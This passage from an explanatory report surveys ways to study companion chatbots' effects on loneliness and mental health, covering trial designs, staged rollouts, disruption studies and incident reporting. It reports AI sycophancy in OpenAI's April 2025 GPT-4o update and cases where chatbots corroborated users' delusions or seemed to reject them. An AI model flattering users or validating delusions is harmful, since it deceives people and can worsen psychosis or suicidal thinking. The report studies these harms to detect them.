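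The bias can also make a product look worse than it is. If the people it harms become dependent and stay, while contented users get bored and leave, the two groups would swap dropout rates. The July users would then include 150 people whom the chatbot had made lonelier and 200 whom it hadn't, so the share made lonelier would be 43%. Without knowing who left and why, researchers can't tell whether a study of existing users overstates or understates the harm.

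The solution is a new-user design, in which researchers take the first measurements before people start using the chatbot and keep following those who stop. Many people probably stop using companion chatbots early, since most participants in the Replika trial had stopped using it within weeks of the trial's end.

It is late to begin a cohort study of chatbot use in general. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports a Common Sense Media survey in which nearly half of children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot or AI companion, rising to nearly three quarters by age 13. A study of first use would have to recruit children at about age eight. A new product is much easier to study because everyone who uses it on launch day is a new user.

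### Imitating a trial

A related method, called target trial emulation, starts with the trial that researchers would run if they could. They write down its rules and then follow them as closely as possible with data on people who made their own choices. For a companion chatbot, the plan might be:

| | The ideal trial | The imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Adults who have never used a companion chatbot | The same, according to a survey in January |
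| Groups | Chance decides who starts using one | People who start in February, and similar people who don't |
| Start of follow-up | The day of assignment | 1 March for both groups |
| People who stop or start later | They stay in their original group | The same |
| Outcome | Loneliness a year later | The same |

Writing the plan down prevents some easy mistakes. A researcher with a year of survey data might define users as people who were still using the chatbot in December, which would exclude everyone who had stopped. No trial could select people that way, because nobody knows on the day of assignment who will still be using it in December.

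Even with the plan, chatbot use is not randomly assigned. Researchers can match people on loneliness, age and number of friends in January, but those who started using a chatbot in February may have done so because of something that happened in between. It may help to compare them with people who responded to loneliness in another way, such as joining a dating app or a running club, since both groups would at least have had a similar reason to act. But if the chatbot users ended up lonelier than that group, the study would not show whether they would have been better off doing nothing.

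*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) comes fairly close to this approach. It used Reddit posts, partly because surveys and interviews depend on people's memories. It compared Replika users with similar people over time, as HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* explains. The Replika users' posts came to contain more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of the comparison groups.

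The researchers' own interviews cast doubt on HIIT's description of this as one of the first causal studies of its kind. Many of the 18 AI companion users they interviewed had turned to the companions during a period of loneliness, grief or the end of a relationship. Matching can account for a breakup only if the data contain some trace of it. People who discover an online community of Replika users may also write more openly about feelings they already had.

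### Adding chatbot questions to existing cohorts

Researchers who want measurements from before a launch often won't have time to recruit thousands of people. An existing cohort would solve this if its questions cover both chatbots and social life.

The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, the best-known American youth cohort, set out in 2016 to enrol 10,000 children aged 9 to 10 and follow them for ten years. *Prospective Associations Between Early Adolescent Problematic Screen Use, Mental Health, Sleep* (2026) used it to examine whether addiction-like screen use at 11 or 12 predicted depression, suicidal behaviour and poor sleep a year later. ABCD's timing is unfortunate for research on chatbots, because the study began six years before the release of ChatGPT and has nearly finished collecting data, according to Psychiatric News' *10 Years of the ABCD Study* (2026).

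Several newer surveys include questions about AI. Gotkine (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Often Used by Teens for Mental Health Advice* that almost one in five American adolescents said they used chatbots for such advice. That figure is useful for planning, but it provides a baseline only if researchers can survey the same teenagers again. This is easier with a standing panel, whose members have agreed to answer repeated surveys. Pew Research Center asked such a panel about AI in February 2026 (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). If the same panel also answered questions about loneliness and contact with friends, researchers could look up how members were doing before they started using a new product.

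A panel has to be large because few of its members will start using any one product. Detecting an effect of 0.1 SD takes about 7.84 / 0.1², or 784, new users when non-users far outnumber them. Adjusting for earlier loneliness reduces this to about 400. If 3% of the panel started using the product between two surveys, the panel would need around 13,000 members, somewhat more than ABCD planned to enrol. It would need still more to allow for dropout.

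Researchers also need to word their questions carefully. When Zhang and colleagues asked Character.AI users to pick one main purpose, only 11.8% chose companionship, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their chatbots. For the follow-up study, the team replaced the single choice with a separate rating for each purpose. This was a better question, but it made the answers from the two years not directly comparable. Researchers running an existing cohort should probably ask how often people use chatbots for company, for advice and for tasks, which products they use and when they started, and then keep the wording the same.

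If a British panel had been asking such questions in the autumn of 2026, researchers would have had a baseline when Meta released Muse there in November. But with a survey every four months, they would have had to wait between four and eight months after the launch to compare new users' later loneliness with everyone else's. Most users would benefit from the answer only if the product spread slowly or the company held it back from some of them.

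## Staged rollouts and natural experiments

Large software companies usually release new versions in stages, mainly to look for faults. A company might start with 1% of users, go on to 10% if nothing breaks, and reach everyone within a week or two. If it picks the early users at random, it is running a randomised trial for those few days.

Engineers call a deliberate comparison of two versions an A/B test. Some companies also keep a holdout group, a small random set of users who go without a feature for weeks or months after everyone else has it. They usually do this to check that the feature still increases use after the novelty wears off.

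These tests can be very large. One percent of OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users is 12 million people, whereas the trial in which people gave up ChatGPT had 625. Their weakness is in what companies measure. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's small A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. These measures could look the same for a user who had stopped phoning her sister and one who phoned her every day.

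### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days, although it had done well in an A/B test.

The update combined several changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. In the last stage of training, a model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and highly rated kinds of reply become more likely. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scoring. Each change had looked useful on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main part of the scoring, which had limited flattery. Users' ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them.

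*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT, kept the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety, and tested those on some users. Users preferred the replies of the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

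OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model before release, in what it informally calls vibe checks. The two accounts differ on what these testers noticed. OpenAI writes that some of them felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, the company acted on good figures over the uneasy impressions of a few colleagues.

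OpenAI's release process didn't include a test for sycophancy, although the company had already identified sycophancy as something ChatGPT should avoid, and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Users complained immediately about unearned praise. One jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

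That previous version, released in late March and known as GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged that more than one recent update had this problem. OpenAI still made GG the default again, because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. GPT-5, a less validating model, replaced GPT-4o in August. Users therefore had the worst version for about four days and a milder form of the problem for much longer.

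OpenAI promised to treat faults in a model's behaviour or personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to testers' impressions, sometimes let volunteers try a version first, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from the same week, OpenAI blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. These changes are sensible, but people can be satisfied with ChatGPT for years while seeing less of their friends.

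The commercial pressure also remains. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general have since demanded OpenAI's records on topics including sycophancy and user retention.

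### What the A/B test could have measured

A staged rollout can detect only the harms it measures. OpenAI's A/B test correctly showed that people liked HH. It also showed that they came back more often, which the company counted in HH's favour. But someone who is becoming dependent on a chatbot also comes back every day, so the return rate could rise because a version is useful or because it is harmful.

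Complaints exposed the problem within a weekend because users could see the flattery in a single reply and post a screenshot of it. If talking to ChatGPT led people to invite friends to dinner less often, no screenshot would show it. If HH had made people lonelier without sounding ridiculous, OpenAI would probably have kept it.

A short survey could have helped OpenAI detect social effects. In the three-week trial of sycophancy, people with the flattering chatbot were 0.20 SD less satisfied with their real social interactions. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, OpenAI would have needed about 390 answers per group. If only one user in twenty answered, it would have had to ask about 7,800 people per group, a small number for a company of its size. But each person would have had to keep the same version for three weeks while everyone else waited. HH may also have affected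 people differently from the chatbot in that trial.

In-app surveys will be biased if people who love the new version are more likely to answer. The company can at least check whether response rates differ between the groups, and it can offer to pay a few hundred randomly chosen non-responders to answer.

### Keeping the comparison for longer

The easiest improvement is to release a feature to users in random order. Companies often start with paying subscribers or one country, so early and late users already differ in income, age or habits before the release. A company that wants subscribers to go first can still randomize the order among them, since some would have to wait anyway.

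A longer holdout makes it easier to detect harm that appears slowly or builds up over several updates. Suppose a company releases five updates in a year and each makes users 0.03 SD lonelier. Detecting the effect of one update would take about 17,400 people per group, so the company would probably judge all five harmless. By the end of the year, a holdout group that skipped all five would be 0.15 SD less lonely than everyone else, and detecting that difference would take only about 700 people per group.

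If a company compares each version only with the one before it, a gradual drift never appears as a large difference. In the GPT-4o case, comparing HH with GG would have understated how sycophantic ChatGPT had become, because GG was already sycophantic.

To maintain a holdout group, a company has to keep an old model running, and users in the group may get annoyed and switch to a competitor. They would also miss safety improvements, which would be hard to justify. A reasonable compromise is to give them every safety fix and withhold only changes to personality, voice or memory, as far as engineers can separate these from the safety fixes. The company would also need to establish what users have agreed to before keeping some of them on an old version for a year.

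Another option, the stepped-wedge design, gives everyone the feature in the end. Researchers divide people or places into groups and draw lots for the order in which the groups get it. They measure every group in every period, as in this plan for an affectionate voice released to groups of towns:

| | January to March | April to June | July to September | October to December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
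| Group A | Old voice | New voice | New voice | New voice |
| Group B | Old voice | Old voice | New voice | New voice |
| Group C | Old voice | Old voice | Old voice | New voice |

The analysis has to account for the time of year, because more people have the new voice as the year goes on. If people are lonelier in summer, when friends are away, loneliness in group B may rise in July because of both the season and the voice. Subtracting the rise in group C removes the seasonal part, as in the study of Facebook's arrival at colleges.

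Companies may find this easier to accept than a permanent holdout because everyone eventually gets the new voice, but the comparison is shorter. By the end of September, group A has had the new voice for six months and group C has not had it at all. After that, everyone has it, so the study would miss harm that takes a year to develop. A model update in July would also confound the results, unless every group got it at once and it had the same effect with either voice.

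### When one user affects another

All of these designs can fail if one person's chatbot use affects another person, which statisticians call interference. Suppose everyone lives in a couple, and a new feature makes whoever has it 0.02 SD lonelier and their partner 0.10 SD lonelier. The partner is affected because the user spends the evening talking to the chatbot.

If the company gives the feature to a random half of people, about half the people in each group will have a partner who uses it. Both groups therefore become 0.05 SD lonelier because of their partners' use, and the difference between them is only the 0.02 SD caused by people's own use. If the company then releases the feature to everyone, people will become 0.12 SD lonelier, six times what the trial found. A bigger trial would estimate the 0.02 SD more precisely but would still miss the effect of partners' use. Assigning couples,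 so that both partners have the feature or neither does, would let the company estimate the full 0.12 SD.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue more broadly, drawing on social media, that the effect on society can differ from the sum of the effects on individuals. They cite an experiment on Facebook during an American election, in which some users could announce that they had voted and see how many others had. Comparing them with users who saw no such information suggested about 60,000 extra votes. But those users also influenced their Facebook friends, which led to another 280,000 votes and made the total effect more than five times the direct one.

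Trials of individuals could also overestimate the effect on society, because people sometimes compensate for one another. If half a class spent lunch with their chatbots, the other half might get to know each other better. Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect underestimates to be more common in research on social media, and think researchers have been too quick to take small effects in these trials as reassurance about society.

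Interference is probably weaker for chatbots than for social media, and it matters only for some decisions. A woman deciding whether to take two weeks off ChatGPT can learn from an ordinary trial what is likely to happen to her while everyone else keeps using it. But a government deciding whether every school should have AI tutors needs to know what happens when the whole class has one.

### Releasing to whole schools or towns

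A cluster trial answers part of that second question by assigning whole groups, such as schools or towns, so that the result includes the effects classmates have on one another. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend this approach and note that social media companies have long used versions of it to test features, by assigning connected users together. The academics who worked with Meta to study the 2020 election nevertheless assigned people individually.

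Cluster trials need many more people, because pupils at the same school resemble one another. They share teachers, a neighbourhood and perhaps a bad winter, so the two-hundredth pupil at a school adds less information than the first pupil at another. The intracluster correlation, *ρ*, measures this resemblance as the share of all variation in loneliness that lies between schools. If individual scores have a variance of *σ*² and researchers survey *m* pupils per school, the variance of a school's average is:

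(*σ*² / *m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which the trial's sample size has to be multiplied. *ρ* would be 0 and the design effect would be 1 if pupils at the same school were no more alike than pupils at different schools. If all the pupils at a school gave identical answers, *ρ* would be 1 and the whole school would provide only as much information as one pupil.

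Suppose researchers survey 200 pupils per school and *ρ* is 0.02, so that only 2% of the variation lies between schools. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.02, or 4.98. A trial that randomizes individuals needs about 1,570 people per group to detect an effect of 0.1 SD. A trial that randomizes schools needs 4.98 times as many, or about 7,800 per group, which means 40 schools with the chatbot and 40 without.

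| Pupils surveyed per school | *ρ* | Design effect | Pupils per group | Schools per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 3,100 | 63 |
| 200 | 0.02 | 4.98 | 7,800 | 40 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 10.95 | 17,200 | 86 |

Surveying more pupils at each school helps less and less. With *ρ* at 0.02, the trial would need at least 32 schools per group (1,570 × 0.02, rounded up) even if each had a million pupils. Because the required number of schools depends heavily on *ρ*, researchers should estimate it from a first survey before deciding how many schools to recruit. Measuring loneliness beforehand reduces the required sample here too. Randomizing couples requires far fewer participants than randomizing schools because each cluster has only two people. Even if partners' loneliness correlated at 0.3, the design effect would be just 1.3.

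A trial with eighty schools is large but not unreasonable, particularly if a company already plans to offer schools a product and can randomize which schools get it first. Keeping pupils at the comparison schools from using the same chatbot is harder, because the company can control school accounts fairly well but has little control over what teenagers use on their phones. If a fifth of those pupils used it at home, and it had the same effect on them, the measured difference would shrink from 0.10 to 0.08 SD and each group would need about 62 schools instead of 40.

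Assigning schools still captures only part of the effect on society. Pupils have friends outside their school, and giving a chatbot to 40 schools in different places will not reach enough of any one town's young people to close its youth club. Assigning towns would capture more, but few companies could persuade enough towns to wait, and towns differ in more ways than schools do. No trial can measure habits that spread through a whole country over ten years. Researchers can only study those by comparing countries or generations, and they cannot be sure what else differed between them.

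### Sudden changes to companion chatbots

In a natural experiment, an event outside researchers' control changes some people's situation at a particular moment, which can give researchers a comparison they didn't have to arrange. Facebook's spread from college to college was one such event. There have been many others involving companion chatbots, mostly when a company took something away from users.

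The best-known natural experiment began on 3 February 2023, when Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic role-play for users in all countries without warning. Companions that had flirted the day before now answered "let's change the subject". In March the company let people who had joined before February restore the old version.

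For *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 of 3,072 (0.13%) before the update to 63 of 9,721 (0.65%) after it. The share of posts with a negative tone rose by about 11 percentage points. That share had fallen by a point over the same weeks of 2022, and it fell around a later Replika update that added a feature, so neither the season nor updates in general can easily explain the rise.

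The study is good evidence that the change upset people, but it doesn't show how many. Replika had about 2.5 million active users, and the number of posts per day quadrupled, presumably because angry and grieving users had a new reason to write. Word-matching is also a rough way to find distress. When the researchers read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious mental health problems, only 34 explicitly mentioned any, though 32 blamed them on changes to Replika.

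They then ran an experiment in which 320 users of AI companions imagined an update. Expected mourning averaged about 8 out of 100 if the companion stayed the same, 51 if it turned cold, and 39 if it turned cold but users could go back to the old version. Imagined feelings are weaker evidence than actual ones, but the researchers randomly assigned the updates. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a related survey taken shortly after the real change, in which users who thought their Replika had become someone else reported more mourning and worse well-being.

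Because a disruption at one company might be unusual, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, compiled 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, from complete shutdowns to shorter chat histories. For 19 of the disruptions, they could analyse Reddit discussions, which totalled about 7.1 million posts and comments. They used an interrupted time series, which projects the trend from the 90 days before an event and compares it with the 14 days after. To account for outside events, they also tracked communities about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa.

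On average, when a disruption began, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10%, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 12%. If 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 1.1% would afterward. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1% lower odds to 25% higher.

The kind of change mattered more. When a company removed something that relationships depended on, such as a particular model or romantic conversation, the odds of suicidal expression rose about 46% more than after other disruptions. Loneliness rose about 49% more when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to save old conversations. These comparisons rest on only 19 events. The researchers generally counted an event only if users had complained about it or lost access altogether, so the results don't apply to the average software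 update.

Half of the 30 disruptions happened at least partly for safety, legal or similar reasons. In October 2025, for example, after the suicide of a 14-year-old user and heavy legal pressure, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by late November and limit them to two hours a day until then. Do and colleagues note that the loss greatly distressed some users. They found no clear sign that disruptions affecting children or other vulnerable people had worse effects than others, but their analysis covered few such events, and distressed minors may not post about them on Reddit.

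The ban could have supported a much stronger study. It applied to users a month short of their eighteenth birthday but not to users a month past it, who are otherwise nearly the same. Researchers could have surveyed both groups between the announcement and the ban, and again in the spring, and compared how their loneliness changed. They would have needed Character.AI's help to find enough users close to the limit, and some of the 17-year-olds would have lied about their age. Other companies will probably introduce age limits, and researchers could run the same kind of study whenever a company announces one in advance.

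### Why losing a companion is not the reverse of getting one

The grief reported in these studies is better evidence that people were attached to their companions than that the companions had been keeping them well.

Arrivals and shutdowns also affect different people. A companion's arrival affects everyone who tries it, including the many who lose interest within weeks, whereas a shutdown mostly affects those who stayed and became attached. The timing differs as well, because a relationship with a chatbot may take months to form but can end in an afternoon. Two weeks of Reddit posts capture the worst of the shock, and Do and colleagues found that stress began to ease over that period.

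Hysteresis, which makes withdrawal trials hard to interpret, also applies here. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, in which switching on the platform's recommendation algorithm affected people who had not been using it, but switching it off had no detectable effect on people who were used to it.

Disruption studies are much better at showing how users are affected when a companion is taken away. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, report that users describe grief comparable to losing a person, and that no platform has deliberately designed how such a relationship should end. Do and colleagues found that companies gave adequate warning in only 10 of the 30 cases and practical help in 8. A regulator or company ordering a recall could require both warning and help.

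Withdrawing a model probably also upsets users more the longer they have used it. When OpenAI pulled the flattering update after four days in April 2025, most complaints had been about the update itself. When it first removed GPT-4o in August, people had been talking to that model for more than a year, and many protested that they had lost a friend.

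## Incident reports and medical records as early warning

OpenAI heard within a weekend that its April 2025 update flattered people, because users complained in public. The company is much less likely to hear about a psychotic episode. Relatives usually notice first, then perhaps a doctor, who may never learn that the patient had been talking to a chatbot every night. Drug regulators have long collected reports about medicines from relatives and doctors. Their methods suit the rare, severe harms that trials miss, but not loneliness, because hardly anyone would report feeling slightly lonelier.

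### How regulators find a signal

The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs the Yellow Card scheme, which relies on voluntary reports of suspected harm from doctors, patients and carers. According to the MHRA's *What happens after you report?*, the scheme exists to give early warning that a product's safety may need further investigation. Regulators use the term "signal" for a pattern of reports that deserves investigation.

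One way to find signals is disproportionality analysis, which tests whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a product. Suppose a regulator has 2,000 reports about chatbots:

| | Delusions | Anything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| All other chatbots | 90 | 1,710 | 1,800 |

The proportional reporting ratio compares the two shares:

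(30 / 200) / (90 / 1,800) = 0.15 / 0.05 = 3

Delusions are three times as common among reports about chatbot A as among reports about the other chatbots. A common rule of thumb is to investigate when this ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

The regulator can calculate this ratio without knowing how many people use each chatbot, but it only compares reports and doesn't measure risk. Suppose chatbot A's maker retires a popular version and 400 users report grief. Delusions are now 30 of 600 reports, or 5%, and the ratio falls to 1, although the number of people who have had delusions hasn't changed. The ratio would also be 1 if every chatbot caused delusions equally often. A drug database has less trouble with this because it covers thousands of unrelated medicines.

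Regulators can also compare the number of cases they observe with the number they would expect without the feature. If 30 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year, a million people who start using a new voice feature should have about 25 in the first month. Sixty confirmed cases would be alarming, though the feature might have attracted people already at risk. Five reports would not be reassuring, because if doctors report one case in ten, there were 50 episodes, twice the expected number.

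### Why most harm goes unreported

The MHRA commissioned focus groups and interviews with 200 people, including users of mental health apps, teenagers and professionals such as GPs, for *Digital Mental Health Technology* (Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad, 2025). Few users had heard of the Yellow Card scheme, and nobody, including the doctors, thought of it unprompted as the place to report a harmful app. Most users said they wouldn't report suspected harm because they didn't know how, expected it to make no difference, or thought it would be too hard while they were unwell. Filing a Yellow Card report also doesn't get the person treatment or compensation.

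Humphreys and colleagues divide reporting into four stages. A person has to understand that the product could do harm, recognise that it has, know where to report it, and feel motivated to do so. If half of the people who reached each stage got past it, only one in sixteen would send a report.

Publicity can suddenly change that fraction. If a newspaper ran a story about delusions and chatbot A, and 30 more people then reported old episodes, the ratio in the original table would jump from 3 to 5.2 with no new cases. A regulator also can't calculate risk from reports without knowing how many people use the chatbot. Thirty reports might come from ten thousand users or ten million, and usually only the company knows which.

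### Psychiatric records in Denmark and Tennessee

Medical records reduce the problem of under-reporting, because a doctor only has to mention the chatbot in the patient's notes. Aarhus University's *New research* describes how Søren Dinesen Østergaard's team searched 10.7 million notes from the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark, covering September 2022 to June 2025. The team looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings that ChatGPT had supplied.

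The words appeared in 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use had possibly harmed 38 patients. Delusions were the most common problem, in 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 6 and eating disorders in 5. Notes about 32 patients described uses that seemed constructive, such as learning about an illness or easing loneliness.

Thirty-eight patients are 0.07% of the total, but this isn't the rate of harm, because staff didn't routinely ask about chatbots and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only Replika. The 30% figure (38 of 126) overstates how many of the patients who used chatbots were harmed by them, since staff are presumably more likely to write about chatbot use that worries them. Østergaard thinks that many more cases went undetected, and that the number found rose over time partly because staff became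 more aware of the problem, and both may well be true.

The team acknowledges that the study can't show chatbots made anyone worse, because nobody knows how these patients would have fared without chatbots. It also counted patients whose delusions were about a chatbot, though people have long had delusions about new technologies.

In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these groups. They searched the December 2022 to April 2026 notes of 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville and kept the patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. In 28 patients, chatbot use appeared to have worsened the psychosis. Another 28 had AI in their delusions but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used chatbots for ordinary things such as recipes.

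Of the 28 whose psychosis seemed to have worsened, 17 were in their first psychotic episode, a much higher proportion than in the other two groups. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of psychosis are especially vulnerable. Alternatively, doctors may look harder for a trigger when a patient has never been psychotic before. Twenty-five of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before, and the researchers classed only three as previously healthy people in whom a chatbot had brought on new symptoms.

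Staff recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, but this is weak evidence that GPT-4o was responsible. About 23 of the study's 40 months came after the release, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases in that period. Growing use and awareness of chatbots could easily account for the other eight. Staff named ChatGPT in their notes in only 15 cases.

The prevalence of 0.013% that Bergson and colleagues report is the share of mental health patients whose notes link a chatbot to worsening psychosis. They also write that it converges with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but that estimate measures something different, because it covers all users and includes symptoms whatever their cause.

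Asking patients directly might find far more cases. In *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort*, an audit at a Nigerian clinic, clinicians questioned 28 patients about technology and stress. Three said their suicidal thoughts had worsened after a chatbot seemed to reject or dismiss them. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that chatbots can do harm by seeming to reject people as well as by flattering them, and a company that tested only for sycophancy would miss this.

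Even careful questioning may not establish whether heavy chatbot use or the illness came first. People becoming manic often sleep very little, which leaves more time for ChatGPT, so heavy use may be an early symptom. Dated chat logs could help establish the order. UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford that will compare patients' logs with their treatment records. If a patient's messages were grandiose before the chatbot agreed with any of them, the chatbot probably didn't start the delusion, though it may have made it worse.

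### Single cases and collected accounts

A case report gives much more detail about one patient. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London emergency department with delusions of grandeur after a week without sleep. Her parents had found thousands of messages on her phone, going back three months, in which a chatbot suggested she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and intermittent confusion, which can be signs of a physical illness that causes psychosis. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors considered the chatbot one of several factors and not the main cause.

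Cases like these show that a chatbot can become part of a psychotic episode, and how. They can't show how often it happens.

The largest collection of accounts comes from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who have had delusions involving chatbots and for their families. Its founder cited 350 submitted cases in March 2026, according to Futurism. The Guardian, quoted in Irish Tech News, reported the same month that the group's stories included 15 suicides and 90 hospitalisations. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 accounts submitted through the group's website, some of them about a relative or friend. Pairs of raters with clinical experience checked each account for delusional beliefs. The accounts often described intensive use and a chatbot that seemed to agree with the delusion, but people who used chatbots just as intensively without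 harm had no reason to submit an account.

The group also supplied many of the chat logs in the Stanford-led research on delusional spirals. The same person could therefore appear in the logs, in the 185 accounts and in a newspaper, and a reader might mistake these for three separate pieces of evidence.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, August 2026) covered 119 articles and found that the actual rate of nearly every kind of harm was unclear. The strongest evidence was for people thinking or studying less well after handing mental work to a chatbot. Of seven articles on AI psychosis, six were conceptual and one tested chatbots on simulated users, so none drew on medical records. One of the 36 articles on dependence followed 3,843 adolescents over time and found that anxiety and depression predicted later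 dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse.

The reviewers left out articles about benefits, so the review can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

### When news coverage becomes the data

*Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Hudon, 2026) found 71 news articles about psychiatric harm linked to chatbots, covering only 36 different cases. Of the 61 articles with enough detail to classify, 35 were about a suicide and one cited police or medical records. Journalists tend to write about deaths, especially of teenagers, so these counts are weak evidence of which harms are most common.

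An incident database built from the news has the same bias and can add its own errors. The OECD runs a monitor that collects news articles about AI and uses AI to explain why each event counts as an "incident", meaning AI has led to harm, or a "hazard", meaning it plausibly could. OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) lists the Danish study itself as an incident. The AI-generated explanation is that chatbot use "has directly led to" worse mental health, which the Danish team specifically did not conclude. OECD's *AI Chatbots in Mental Health Linked to Harm and Lawsuits* is a single entry based on an article about many users and several lawsuits.

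Counting these entries is a poor way to tell whether harm is rising, because they are a mixture of patients, studies and newspaper features. The monitor is more useful for noticing a kind of harm that nobody had thought of.

News coverage can also change the medical data. In January 2026 the New York Times published the experiences of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists with patients who used chatbots, most of them negative, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*. A doctor who read the article might start asking new patients about ChatGPT, and hospital notes would then mention it more often even if no more patients were falling ill. Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) add in *An Echo Chamber of One* that people may interpret their own experiences as "AI psychosis" after seeing the term online.

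Researchers can partly check for this by counting harmless mentions of chatbots too. If notes about recipes and homework increase as fast as notes about delusions, staff are probably just writing about chatbots more. Researchers can also track the total number of first psychotic episodes, which doesn't depend on whether anyone suspects a chatbot, but this total would reveal only fairly large effects. In a hospital network with 1,000 first episodes a year, the count would typically vary by about 32 through chance alone, so ten extra cases would be indistinguishable from normal variation.

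Reports that follow publicity still deserve attention, because some people come forward only after learning that others had the same experience. Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health* notes that early warnings in medicine often come from outside formal research, and gives thalidomide as an example.

### A Yellow Card for chatbots

Au Yeung and colleagues propose adapting the Yellow Card scheme to cover mental health harm from AI. Doctors would ask patients about chatbot use as routinely as they ask about drugs and alcohol. Researchers and developers would use the reports to find and fix faults, and regulators would check that the fixes were made.

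The scheme already accepts reports about software and AI, but only if they count as medical devices. MHRA's *Report on Adverse Event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies (DMHTs)* (2025) says that makers of a therapy chatbot should report, for example, that it enabled suicidal thoughts or delusions. ChatGPT probably falls outside the scheme. MHRA's *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) considered general-purpose models unlikely to qualify as devices if their developers made no medical claims. Yet the Danish team searched for ChatGPT, and Vanderbilt's doctors named it more often than any other product.

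For a medicine, the MHRA asks for the brand, any batch number, the patient's medical history and other medicines, and the dates of treatment and symptoms, according to Pulse, a magazine for British GPs. A chatbot report could follow the same pattern, with some additions from the questions that Au Yeung and colleagues want psychiatrists to ask:

| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Product, model version, and whether voice or memory was on | Investigators can tell which release to examine |
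| Date of first use, hours per day, and use at night | They can see whether use increased before the symptoms or after them |
| Date of the first symptoms, according to someone else if possible | The patient may not remember or recognise when they began |
| Earlier illness, drugs, lost sleep, and recent events such as a bereavement | Any of these might explain the episode without the chatbot |
| What happened when the person stopped using it | Recovery after stopping is a clue, though treatment often starts at the same time |
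| The chat log, or the relevant part of it | Investigators can read what the chatbot actually told the person |

Few users could name their model version, so the app would have to add it to the report automatically. The chat log is the most valuable item and the hardest to ask for, because it may contain a person's most private thoughts and other people's secrets. A report should still count without a log.

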